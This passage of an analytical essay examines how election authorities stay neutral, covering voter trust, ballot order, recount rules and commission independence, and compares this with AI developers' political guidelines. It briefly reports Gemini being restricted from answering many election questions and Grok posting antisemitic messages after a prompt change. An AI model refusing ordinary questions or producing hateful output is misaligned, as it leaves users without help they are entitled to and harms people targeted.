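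In the Pew survey, 44% of Republican voters were confident in the 2026 mail count, compared with 41% after the 2022 midterms. Republicans won the House in 2022 and did badly in 2026, so a winner effect should have lowered their confidence, but it barely changed. Lasting suspicion of mail voting, which Trump has attacked for years, fits these figures better than disappointment with a result. Administrators may have unintentionally contributed, since *The Confidence Earthquake* (Clark and Stewart, 2021) links the rapid expansion of mail voting in 2020 to substantial changes in trust.

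Leaders may find it harder to end suspicion of elections than to start it. Experiments with leaders' messages have had mixed results, and *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In one, Republicans became more trusting after seeing leaders affirm the 2020 result. In another, messages from the Republicans Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger made no difference.

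### Distance and unfamiliarity

MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence* (2021) reports a survey of Americans taken before the 2020 election. Thirty-eight per cent were very confident in the count of their own vote, 35% in their county's count, 29% in their state's and 15% in the nation's. After the 2026 midterms, 94% of voters told Pew that their own community had run its elections well, and 83% said the same of the country. These opinions are hard to reconcile, because national elections are made up of local ones. Both could be right if a few badly run places spoiled the national result, but a voter in Ohio has little direct knowledge of whether Arizona is one of them.

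Sances and Stewart suggest that people rely more on party when they know less about a service. That would explain why the winner effect is larger for the national count than for people's own votes. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?*, Gaudette said that people's trust in another state's elections also depends on which party that state favours.

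Anything unfamiliar can have a similar effect. In 2008, voters in counties that had replaced electronic machines with paper ballots were 12 points less likely to be very confident in their own vote than voters in counties that had used paper throughout, even though many activists regarded paper as safer. The difference had disappeared by 2012, so the change itself may have unsettled people. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues) found that slow results lower trust, and that explaining the delay in advance counters the effect. When the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022) tested election messages, participants even read "I Voted" stickers as partisan unless they had equal amounts of red and blue.

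### Why both sides can see bias against them

Party loyalty can also change how people perceive the same material. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. A Lebanese militia had carried out the massacre while Israeli forces controlled the area. Pro-Israeli students judged 16% of the references to Israel favourable and 57% unfavourable. Pro-Arab students, watching the same tape, judged 42% favourable and 26% unfavourable. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side and would turn neutral viewers against its own.

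The paper proposes two mechanisms. In the first, both groups see the same content but hold it to different standards. People who are certain that their side is right think that giving the other side a hearing already concedes too much. In the second, the groups notice and remember different things, so they are in effect judging different programmes. The students' differing estimates of the favourable references suggest the second mechanism, but both could apply.

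This was a small experiment on one emotional subject, but a 2011 review by Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim pooled 34 studies and found a moderate effect overall. An election authority's most committed critics may therefore be sincere and still be unable to recognise a neutral decision, because each side thinks the middle is closer to its own position than it really is.

### Ticks and crosses in Australia

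On 14 October 2023, Australians voted on whether to put an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander advisory body, known as the Voice, into the constitution. The ballot paper had a single box in which voters had to write "Yes" or "No". Some people always ignore such instructions, so the law has a "savings provision", which requires officials to count a ballot according to the voter's intention, as far as that intention is clear.

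In the Voice referendum, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) would count a tick as a Yes but reject a cross as informal (invalid). It was following advice from 1988, when government lawyers told the commission that a tick clearly signals approval but a cross is ambiguous, because many people write a cross to mean "no" while many forms ask people to mark their choice with one.

In August 2023 the electoral commissioner, Tom Rogers, explained the practice in a television interview. Peter Dutton, the opposition leader and a No campaigner, complained that it gave the Yes side an advantage. The complaint had some substance, because a careless Yes voter's tick would be counted but a careless No voter's cross would not. The AEC aimed to be neutral and applied the same test, whether the voter's intention was clear, to every mark, but that test could still exclude more ballots from one side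 than the other.

The alternatives also had problems. Rejecting ticks as well would have looked more even, but it would have discarded ballots whose meaning was plain. Counting crosses as No would have turned some Yes votes into No votes. Changing a 35-year-old practice weeks before the vote, at one campaign's request, would also have given the other campaign stronger grounds for complaint than the first campaign had.

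The AEC kept the rule. In a public statement, it called much of the commentary factually incorrect, set out the law and the history, and pointed out that only 0.86% of ballots at the previous referendum, in 1999, had been informal for any reason. It also answered people on social media and repeated its instruction to write "Yes" or "No" in full, since the dispute didn't affect voters who did so. Clive Palmer, the businessman who founded the United Australia Party, and Ralph Babet, its only senator, took the commission to the Federal Court. In September Justice Steven Rares dismissed their case, agreeing that a cross on its own did not make the voter's intention clear.

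No won by about 60% to 40%. Just under 1% of ballots were informal, so the rule could not have changed the result even if all of them had been marked with a cross. But nobody could have been certain of that in August, so the AEC's better defence was that the rule was old, public and had a reason unrelated to the Voice.

### Can officials' messages raise trust?

If voters distrust elections partly because they know little about them, explaining the safeguards should help. Gaudette and colleagues tested this with 8,338 people just after the 2022 midterms. They showed some people real videos from election officials, most of which simply described procedures, and showed control groups a car or insurance advertisement. Officials' videos about their own state or county raised trust in that state's elections by 0.12 points on average on a four-point scale. That is about a fifth of the gap between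 Democrats and Republicans before the videos, which is a good result for 30 seconds of video. The effect ranged from 0.07 points in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas.

The parties' responses to the study's videos from Virginia and Maricopa County, Arizona, did not differ significantly. Videos about a viewer's own state mainly raised trust in that state, and videos about other states mainly raised trust elsewhere. If participants had just been saying what the researchers wanted to hear, their answers would probably not have followed the subject of the video so closely.

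Another set of experiments, in the United States and Brazil, tested "prebunking", which means answering false claims before people encounter them. In one comparison reported by Scientific American, belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who received the facts with a warning about false claims, and 10.6% among people who received the facts alone. The warning seems to have added nothing. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes the effect to new facts about how officials secure elections, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025).

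The people in these experiments had agreed to take a survey and watch a video. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment with less favourable results, which Kousser and colleagues ran during the 2024 presidential campaign. A statistical model identified about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to be sceptical of elections. The researchers randomly assigned roughly half of them to receive videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws protecting Texas elections. A month into the campaign, a survey of about 6,400 of these voters found no increase in general confidence and no decrease in the belief that non-citizens vote. Trust in voting by mail may have risen slightly.

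Several differences could explain the gap. Many people in the Houston group may never have looked at the material, and the researchers chose an audience that would be hard to persuade. The effects may also fade. *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues) found that officials' videos raised trust even when claims of fraud followed them, but the gain had disappeared a week later. A campaign that lasts until election day could in principle keep renewing the gain, but the Houston campaign did roughly that.

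*Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment with 14,000 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms. Messages stressing that both parties oversee elections raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that people who believed the election would be run properly felt less need to take part. A message meant to reassure everyone does not have a neutral effect if it lowers turnout more in one party, as it did here.

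None of these experiments varied how well officials had run the election. A confident video would presumably also raise trust in a badly run election. Officials have good reason to explain their safeguards, but a rise in trust afterwards is evidence that the explanation was persuasive, and only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

### What a neutral body can learn from complaints

A complaint of bias should worry an election authority only to the extent that actual bias would make the complaint more likely. Suppose that 60% of a losing party's supporters would call a fair count unfair, and 70% would call a rigged one unfair. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance of rigging, and then heard a randomly chosen supporter complain, should raise that estimate only to about 11.5%. These numbers are invented, but the surveys suggest that real complaints from losers are often similarly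 weak evidence. Even a thousand complaints add little if they all repeat what the same party leader said.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that an election authority is fair, though officials and journalists sometimes reason that if everyone is angry, they must be in the middle. The hostile media effect predicts that both sides will complain about a neutral body, but also about a moderately slanted one, because the favoured side's committed supporters will think it should have gone further. An incompetent office will also annoy everyone. If one side complains more, that doesn't show which way the authority leans, since that side may have lost or have leaders who encourage complaining.

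A complaint becomes informative when it names something others can check. On election day in 2000, voters in Palm Beach County complained that the butterfly ballot had confused them, before anyone knew Florida would decide the presidency. They described a specific fault, and the absentee ballots later provided a way to test it. The complaint about ticks and crosses was also specific, and it correctly identified an asymmetry, although the asymmetry had a good reason and turned out to be small. In both cases the useful response was to investigate the claim, whatever the motives behind it. Complaints that run against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, such as a winning candidate's objection to how officials handled the loser's ballots.

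AI developers should read complaints of political slant in the same way. A user who says only that an assistant is biased is reporting a feeling, which may have more to do with the user's politics than with the answer. But if the user says the assistant gave four arguments for one side and one for the other, the developer can check by repeating the request with the parties swapped.

A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that an election was fair. Winners rarely complain about a count, and people can't complain about unequal treatment they can't see. In the email experiment by White and colleagues, election offices were less likely to reply to voters with Latino names. A real voter who got no reply would not have known that other voters were more likely to get one.

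## Which written rules keep an official's opinions out of the work?

Written rules can protect an election from officials' opinions in two ways. A specific rule leaves the official little to decide. A rule written before anyone knew whom it would help keeps out the preferences of the people who wrote it. Many rules do only one of these. When the Australian Electoral Commission came under attack over ticks and crosses in the Voice referendum, its best defence was that its rule was decades older than the referendum.

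### Who comes first on the ballot

Some candidate has to be listed first on the ballot, and being first can win votes. Some of the best estimates of this effect come from California, which has drawn the order by lot since 1975, so the candidates listed first differ from the others only by chance. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) analysed the state's elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, being listed first helped candidates of every party, generally by one to three percentage points in the major parties, and it could have changed the winner in about 9% of races. In general elections, it made no significant difference to Democrats and Republicans, but it helped minor parties and candidates for nonpartisan offices, who gained about three points.

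Voters seem to rely on the order of names on the ballot when they have little other information. Darren Grant (2017) found much larger effects in the Texas primaries and runoffs of 2014, where moving from last to first added nearly ten percentage points to a candidate's vote share in contests for judgeships and other obscure posts.

An official who could choose the order could therefore help a friend considerably. Florida prevents this with a 1951 law that gives first place to the party that won the last election for governor. George W. Bush was listed first on the butterfly ballot because his brother Jeb, also a Republican, was governor. County supervisors have no say in the order, but the legislators who passed the law were mostly Democrats and presumably expected their party to keep the governorship. In 2019 a federal judge struck the law down, accepting expert evidence that first place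 gave major-party candidates in Florida about five percentage points. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The five-point estimate is hard to reconcile with California's results, and it comes from elections in which nobody had randomised the order. Even if the true effect is much smaller, the law gives the advantage to the party that already holds the governorship.

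California's method has two steps. First, state officials draw the 26 letters of the alphabet at random and use the result in place of the normal alphabet, for every letter of a surname and not just the first. Suppose four people named Adams, Baker, Chen and Cruz are running for a statewide office, and in the drawn alphabet C comes before B, B before A, and R before H. The order is then Cruz, Chen, Baker, Adams. Second, the order rotates across the state's 80 Assembly districts, with the top name moving to the bottom in each successive district.

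| Assembly district | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cruz | Chen | Baker | Adams |
| 2 | Chen | Baker | Adams | Cruz |
| 3 | Baker | Adams | Cruz | Chen |
| 4 | Adams | Cruz | Chen | Baker |

District 5 repeats district 1, and so on, so each candidate comes first in 20 districts. Now suppose that first place adds three points to a candidate's share of the vote and takes one point from each of the other three. If p is the fraction of the state's votes that come from districts where a candidate is first, the candidate's overall gain in points is

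3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

Without rotation, p is 1 for Cruz and 0 for everyone else, so Cruz gains three points and the others lose one each. With rotation and equal turnout, p is a quarter for everyone and the gain is zero. Turnout is never quite equal, but the error is small. If Cruz's 20 districts cast 28% of the votes, Cruz would gain 0.12 points.

The lottery on its own gives neutral treatment, because every name has the same chance of coming first, but whoever wins the draw keeps the advantage. Adding rotation makes the effect close to neutral too. California's city council and school board elections use the lottery without rotation, so some candidates win office because of the draw, even though no official favoured them. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant (2013) found that candidates listed first in these elections won four to five percentage points more often than they would have if order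 didn't matter.

Rotation doesn't remove every effect of ballot order. Chen follows Cruz in three of four districts, so if coming right after a popular candidate hurts, rotation only partly corrects for it. Rotation also can't put every candidate first when there are more candidates than districts. The 2003 election to replace Governor Gray Davis had 135 candidates and 80 districts, so 55 candidates were not first anywhere.

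### Reading a voter's mark

A rule for ordering names can be mechanical, but a rule for reading badly marked ballots can't, because no legislature can list every mark a voter might make.

Florida's law in 2000 required officials doing a manual recount to look for a clear indication of the voter's intent, but gave little further guidance. In *Bush v. Gore*, the case that ended the recount, the US Supreme Court called this "unobjectionable as an abstract proposition and a starting principle". But each county had to work out the details for itself. Palm Beach County changed its test several times during the count. Broward County used a more forgiving test and found almost three times as many new votes, far more than its larger population would explain.

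Partisanship also has more influence when instructions are vague. Kopko, Bryner and colleagues (2011) ran a simulated recount in which participants judged disputed ballots, some with specific instructions for determining what the voter meant and others with ambiguous ones. Participants' party affected their decisions more when the instructions were ambiguous. The participants were not experienced officials, but the result is direct evidence that a detailed rule can reduce the effect of an opinion without changing the opinion.

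Minnesota's law starts with the same principle as Florida's and then covers common cases. Officials may judge intent only from the face of the ballot. A mark in the wrong place counts if it is close enough to a name to make the choice clear. If a voter marked two names and tried to erase one, the other candidate gets the vote. If a voter marked two names for a single office and erased neither, neither candidate gets the vote. If a voter deliberately makes the ballot identifiable, the whole ballot is void, which makes it harder for voters to sell their votes and prove how they voted.

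The state needed these rules in November 2008, when the Republican senator Norm Coleman led his Democratic challenger, Al Franken, by 215 votes out of about 2.9 million. During the hand recount, the two campaigns challenged more than 6,600 decisions about individual ballots. They later withdrew most of the challenges, which left roughly 1,300 ballots for the State Canvassing Board.

Mark Ritchie, the secretary of state, was elected as a Democrat and chaired the board. The law required him to choose its other four members, two from the state's Supreme Court and two from its district courts. He picked Chief Justice Eric Magnuson and Justice G. Barry Anderson, both appointed by a Republican governor, and district judges Kathleen Gearin and Edward Cleary. The five looked at the ballots in public and ruled on them one at a time.

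The board agreed unanimously on the great majority of the ballots. One voter had chosen Franken but had also written in "Lizard People" and filled in that oval, so the board rejected the ballot as a vote for two candidates. A filled oval with an X through it was harder to judge because the X might be emphasis or a correction. The voter's marks for other offices could help show which.

Unanimity is encouraging, but it doesn't show exactly how much the rules determined. The members heard one another's reasons before voting, and a lone dissenter may have gone along with the rest. It would have been more informative if each member had written down a decision before hearing the others. Still, the margin was so small that a few dozen ballots mattered, so the members had plenty of reason to look for ambiguity.

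Franken led by 49 votes after these rulings. The absentee ballots then caused far more trouble. Some of Minnesota's 87 counties had been stricter than others about the envelopes, and some had rejected valid ballots by mistake. The state Supreme Court allowed such ballots into the recount only if local officials and both campaigns agreed that the rejection was wrong. This added 933 ballots and raised Franken's lead to 225. Coleman sued, a trial court ordered several hundred more ballots counted, and the lead grew to 312. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result on 30 June 2009, almost eight months after the election. One board with a detailed rule had dealt with the disputed marks in a couple of weeks. The envelopes also had a written rule, but dozens of offices had applied it separately, and nobody had made sure they were consistent.

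### Codes of conduct

Most of an election official's work is routine, and no statute covers all of it. Professional codes are meant to fill the gaps. The best-known international one is the *Code of Conduct for the Ethical and Professional Administration of Elections* (1997), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

Its rules on speech are strict. Election administrators should not express a view on anything likely to be an issue in the election, display party symbols or colours, or do anything that others could take as support for a candidate. On service, they should make voting as convenient as they can and give every voter the same quality of help. They should also be ready to justify their decisions and let people see the information behind them. In the United States, a group convened by the American Law Institute published *Ethical Standards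 for Election Administration* in 2024, with similar demands for impartial treatment, transparency and respect for the law. The strict rule on speech is harder to apply there, because an official who ran for office as a Republican has already told the whole county which side they are on. (Codes often limit officials' political activity outside work too.)

Rules about speech mostly protect the appearance of neutrality. An official who never mentions politics still has opinions, and could let them influence where a polling place goes. Requiring officials to explain their decisions constrains their work more, because others can check whether the reason given for one decision was also applied to the next. These rules do little without enforcement, and a code that only requires people to be fair probably has the least effect on those who already believe they are fair.

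### What developers ask of their assistants

AI developers now publish documents that serve a similar purpose. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, the current framework for its Claude models, which it uses in training. An election official would recognise its default for politics. Claude should not normally volunteer its own views on politics, just as people in most public-facing jobs don't. It should be accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives.

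Some of these rules are older than the constitution. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company had used in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid producing rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as political advertising. The second trait can conflict with the promise to make the best case for most viewpoints, since a good persuasive essay for a school debate may also be a good campaign leaflet. A model has to decide which one the user wants, often from the request alone.

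OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec (2025). The version of 27 October 2025 forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. It should present the strongest arguments for each position, and it should generally argue for one side when a user asks. The most recent revision listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which many political questions contain.

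The two companies treat the assistant's own opinions a little differently. Askell and Carlsmith ask for "professional reticence", which allows the assistant to have a view and decline to share it. In one of the answers that OpenAI approves, the assistant says it has no opinions on affirmative action. Election codes are closer to reticence. Everyone knows that officials have opinions, so a clerk who denied having any would be less believable than one who declined to discuss them.

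Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app also call for several points of view on political subjects, unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024, though, Google restricted Gemini from answering many questions about elections. Refusing to answer is the simplest way to remove discretion, but it leaves people without help. The Model Spec rejects it as a general approach, on the grounds that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda".

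xAI has taken another route and published the system prompts for its assistant, Grok, since May 2025. In July of that year the prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the second instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Publishing the prompt let outsiders see what had changed, which is a real advantage over a general statement of principle. But telling an assistant to distrust one group of sources is a different kind of rule from telling it to treat all sources alike.

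### How much the guidelines leave open

Most of these provisions are closer to Florida's "intent of the voter" standard than to Minnesota's list. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the constitution's transparency and detail but notes that many parts of it are broad principles, not clear-cut rules. The model therefore has to use discretion in every political answer.

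The Model Spec, for instance, makes an exception to its rule against taking a stance. The assistant should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Few people would object to either example, but on abortion, one side believes that a ban violates a fundamental right of women and the other believes that abortion violates a fundamental right of the unborn. The text doesn't provide a test for which disputes the exception covers, so somebody has to decide that before the assistant can apply it.

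The same document tells the assistant to give positions attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", which leaves the assistant to weigh the two when they conflict. Neutral terminology is also difficult, because on some subjects every common term is associated with one side. An assistant can fairly safely say "estate tax" instead of "death tax", but "fetus" and "unborn child" each annoy some people, and no third term is in general use.

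The order of arguments closely parallels ballot order, because an assistant that sets out two positions has to put one first. In OpenAI's sample answers on taxing the wealthy and on affirmative action, the case in favour comes first both times. If an assistant always did this, which party's arguments came first would depend on the user's wording, such as whether they asked about raising a tax or cutting it. A developer could have the model choose the order at random, which over many conversations would work like California's rotation. Neither company's political guidelines include such a rule. Nobody seems to have measured how much the order matters in this setting, and it may matter less for two paragraphs than for a long list of unfamiliar judges, but the rule would be easy to adopt and check.

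The nearest thing to Minnesota's list is in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which breaks the objectivity standard down into five faults that a grader can look for in an answer:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts;
- amplifying the political slant of the question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side selectively when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer;
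- declining a political question without a valid reason.

Two people who check the same answer against this list have a fair chance of agreeing, and a better one than if they had only the word "objective". But the fourth fault applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone still has to make the hardest decision, which is whether a viewpoint is legitimate.

### From the text to the product

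A county that lists candidates in the wrong order on its ballots has broken the law, and anyone with a ballot and a copy of the randomly drawn alphabet can prove it. Developers' guidelines work less directly because they describe what the company is trying to train a model to do, and the training may not succeed.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well AI models follow written rules. It turned the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, gave them to 16 models, and had language models judge whether the answers complied. The best Anthropic model averaged 84% compliance with Anthropic's rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% with OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. Newer models have since replaced these, and the prompts were designed to test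 the rules, so failures in ordinary use are probably less common. Even so, 84% compliance would be too low for officials judging disputed ballots in a recount.

The reasons are partly technical. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the opposite of what is written, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a reader can't tell from a provision alone whether the assistant already follows it, whereas a statute has an effective date. OpenAI now publishes compliance scores for each part of the Model Spec, which helps. Anthropic also puts its political standards into Claude's system prompt, which it says makes a substantial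 difference but is "not a foolproof method".

Companies that build products on these models can also change the defaults. In the Model Spec, an instruction from such a company generally outranks the default of objectivity. In one example, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges in its commentary that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic likewise lets businesses configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

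In an election, this would be like California requiring rotation but letting any county choose its own order without telling the voters. The comparison is a little unfair, because a political party is entitled to a chatbot that argues its case, just as it is entitled to leaflets. The problem arises when users don't know whose chatbot it is. The companies promise more for their own apps. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that users' personal settings "don't change the facts". The Model Spec also has a useful rule that users can override objectivity only with an explicit instruction. An assistant that works out that someone is a conservative should therefore not start giving conservative answers, and testers can check whether it does.

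### Rules or judgement

Askell and Carlsmith make a serious case against relying on detailed rules. Judgement can adapt when rules don't cover a situation or when following them rigidly would defeat their purpose. They also argue that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its character more broadly, a concern that doesn't apply to election clerks. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was no use to the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people. By analogy, a model trained to add a counterargument to every political statement might learn to be evasive about everything.

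OpenAI replies that intelligence doesn't settle questions of value. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a fair answer from a very capable model. If the only rule is to be helpful and safe, the model makes that decision, and the public has no specific rule to dispute. Written rules also let users tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a deliberate choice. The two companies differ less than this suggests, since Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions and OpenAI accepts that rules will never capture everything that matters.

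The argument for rules seems stronger for politics, and Askell and Carlsmith make most of it themselves. They think rules make the most sense when errors are severe enough for predictability to be critical, when individual judgement may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions seem to hold for political answers. An assistant can repeat a slanted answer in millions of conversations, its training text may have slanted its judgement, and parties and campaigns have strong reasons to try to influence any answers that look flexible.

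Minnesota's board combined written rules with judgement. The statute decided the common cases, and the members used their judgement on the rest, ruling on each ballot in public, where anyone could compare the rulings. A developer could do the same by setting fixed rules where it can, such as for the order of arguments and the grounds for refusing, and publishing its rulings on hard questions as they come up. The sample answers in the Model Spec are a start, but only a few are about politics, and most of those deal with fairly easy questions.

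Rules about timing are harder for AI developers to copy. American federal courts are generally reluctant to change election rules shortly before a vote, because by then everyone can guess whom a change will help. OpenAI's August revision came 11 weeks before the midterms. Nothing suggests it was meant to help anybody, but the company could just as easily have made a partisan change then. Freezing the political provisions before each election would not work for a product used worldwide, since there is nearly always an election somewhere. A developer could instead write each political rule without naming a party, a politician or a current dispute, and test it with the sides swapped before adopting it.

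## Who can put pressure on the people who are meant to be neutral?

A fair rule gives little protection if someone can dismiss the official who applies it. The government in power usually pays for elections and often appoints the people who run them, and it has a strong interest in the result. In the United States, the pressure can also come from inside the office, because the official in charge may be a candidate. AI developers face both problems, because they want contracts and favourable laws from governments, and several of their leaders spend heavily on elections.

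### Independence on paper and in practice

An election authority has formal independence if the law separates it from the government. It has actual independence if it can apply election law without taking instructions from politicians. An authority can easily have formal independence without actual independence, so *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (Cheeseman and Elklit, 2020) sets out a test that covers both.

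Much of the test concerns appointment, tenure, removal and money. A president who alone appoints the commissioners may never need to threaten them. Short terms let each new government choose its own commission, so the test covers whether commissioners serve beyond the life of a parliament. It also covers who can remove them early and on what grounds. The size of the budget matters less than whether it arrives on time and whether the commission decides how to spend it. Besides these legal questions, the test includes factual ones, such as whether commissioners have ever lost their posts after a problematic election.

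Assessors score a commission's independence by giving up to two points each for leadership, decision-making and finance. A commission with full marks for the first two and none for finance would score four out of six and be rated "moderately independent". Cheeseman and Elklit suggest treating it as not independent at all, which seems right, since a government needs only one effective way to apply pressure.

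Most election authorities depend on the government for money. In *Electoral management and the organisational determinants of electoral integrity*, James, Garnett and colleagues surveyed 78 election bodies in 72 countries. About 72% described themselves as independent, but 88% received funds from their national government.

Legislatures can also change what an authority may do. Canada has had an independent election agency since 1920. *Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph, 2021) reports that a 2014 law prohibited voter education and stopped the country's chief electoral officer from speaking publicly about anything except voting procedures. In 2018, after a change of government, Parliament restored the power to educate voters. New Zealand has more protection against such changes because its Parliament needs a 75% vote to amend six sensitive parts of its electoral law, including the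 voting age and the drawing of boundaries. A governing party therefore usually needs its opponents' consent.

### Does independence improve elections?

Elections tend to be cleaner when the authority running them is independent in practice, while formal independence alone seems to make little difference. The largest study, *Getting away with foul play?* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017), examined 1,047 national elections held between 1990 and 2012. It scored how clean each election was from 0 to 4, using experts' ratings of vote buying, intimidation, violence and irregularities such as ballot-stuffing. Formal independence had no significant effect, and the estimate was negative. But moving from the lowest rating of actual independence to the highest was associated with a rise of about 1.3 points in the election's score. That comparison is within countries over time, so lasting differences between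 countries such as Denmark and Zimbabwe can't explain the rise.

The weak result for formal independence is partly due to which countries adopt it. Many created independent commissions because their elections were already bad, while countries whose ministries ran elections well had less reason to change. The measure of formal independence was also crude, a single yes or no for each country in 2006. Experts from the same research project rated both actual independence and the conduct of elections, so a low opinion of a country could have lowered both ratings and exaggerated the link between them.

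Using more detailed information about how authorities are organised, James, Loeber and colleagues report in *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* that actual independence is still only weakly related to institutional design. But *Building Better Electoral Management?* cites regional studies from Latin America and Africa in which independent authorities did improve elections, and suggests that poor data on design may explain much of the disagreement.

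Other institutions can partly make up for a weak election authority. Birch and Van Ham found that independent courts, free media and active civil society had their largest effects where the authority was least independent. In The Gambia, for example, the president chose the members of the electoral commission. Before by-elections in 2005, the commission decided to let people vote if they had voter cards but were missing from the main register. Four opposition leaders sued, and the High Court stopped this the day before the vote.

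### Does it improve trust?

*Electoral institutions and popular confidence in electoral processes* (Birch, 2008) studied 28 elections and found that voters had less confidence where the electoral authority was formally independent. This doesn't show that independence causes distrust, because countries with a history of dubious elections are more likely both to have sceptical voters and to set up an independent commission.

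People tend to trust elections more where the election authority is independent in practice. Kerr and Lührmann (2016), in *Public Trust in Elections*, combined surveys of 59,904 people in 47 countries with expert ratings of each authority's autonomy, from 0 to 4. Respondents rated how often officials count votes fairly, from 1 to 4. Each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.33 points more trust (95% interval 0.19 to 0.46), after allowing for national income, the electoral system and personal characteristics. Having voted for the winner was associated with a similar increase, of 0.30 points.

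By contrast, trust was lower where the media were freer. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 3, based on how many major news outlets routinely criticised the government, was associated with 0.43 points less trust (interval 0.15 to 0.71). Kerr and Lührmann argue that free media expose manipulation that people would otherwise miss. Rwanda, where they say blatant manipulation caused no public outcry, had an average trust score of 3.08, compared with 2.60 in Ghana. High trust may therefore mean only that people haven't heard about the problems.

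If that explanation is right, autonomy should raise trust more where the media can report on it. The estimates point that way:

gain in trust per point of autonomy = 0.031 + 0.133 × media freedom

The gain is 0.17 points where the media are least free in the sample (about 1.0) and 0.42 points where they are most free (about 3.0). But the interval for the 0.133 estimate runs from −0.06 to 0.33, so the difference could be due to chance, and Kerr and Lührmann go too far in describing this hypothesis as confirmed.

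Trust can be slow to follow reform, as it was in Nigeria. In March 2010, protesters marched to demand the dismissal of the election chief, Maurice Iwu, whom they blamed for a badly run election in 2007 and suspected of loyalty to the ruling party. The government replaced him with Attahiru Jega, an academic with a reputation for independence, and experts rated the election authority as more autonomous. Kerr and Lührmann write that this restored the legitimacy of elections. Yet in their data, Nigerians' trust in the vote count for the 2011 election, which Jega ran, was the lowest of all 47 countries.

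Politicians may notice an election authority's independence sooner than the public does. Rosas (2010), in *Trust in elections and the institutional design of electoral authorities*, compared surveys of legislators and citizens across Latin America. Legislators had more confidence in elections in countries with autonomous authorities, but the effect on citizens was muted. This is plausible, because legislators deal with the authority directly and know who appointed its members. IFES's *Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections*, which covers 18 Latin American countries, found that citizens had more confidence in nonpartisan and independent authorities. But people can have confidence in the authority and still think an election was unfair.

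Even if independence persuades only politicians, it is worth having. Losing politicians decide whether to concede, and their supporters tend to listen to them.

### Officials who campaign in elections they run

Most of these studies are about government pressure on election officials. In the United States, a state's chief election official often belongs to one of the competing campaigns. In 33 states, voters choose this official, usually called the secretary of state, in a partisan election, according to Cerrone's *We Expect Election Referees to Be Neutral*. In *These elections will decide who's in charge of the 2028 presidential election*, Rakich (2026) counted 24 states due to pick their chief official in 2026.

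The most famous example is Katherine Harris, who in 2000 was both Florida's secretary of state and a co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign in the state. She refused to extend the deadline for counties that were still recounting by hand. The state's Supreme Court overruled her, and she later certified Bush's victory. Her legal arguments for the deadline were not absurd, but people knew which result she wanted, so even a correct decision would have looked partisan. Governor Jeb Bush, the candidate's brother, sat on the state board that certified results. He recused himself, meaning he withdrew because he had a personal interest in the decision. His replacement, Bob Crawford, was a Democrat who had endorsed George W. Bush.

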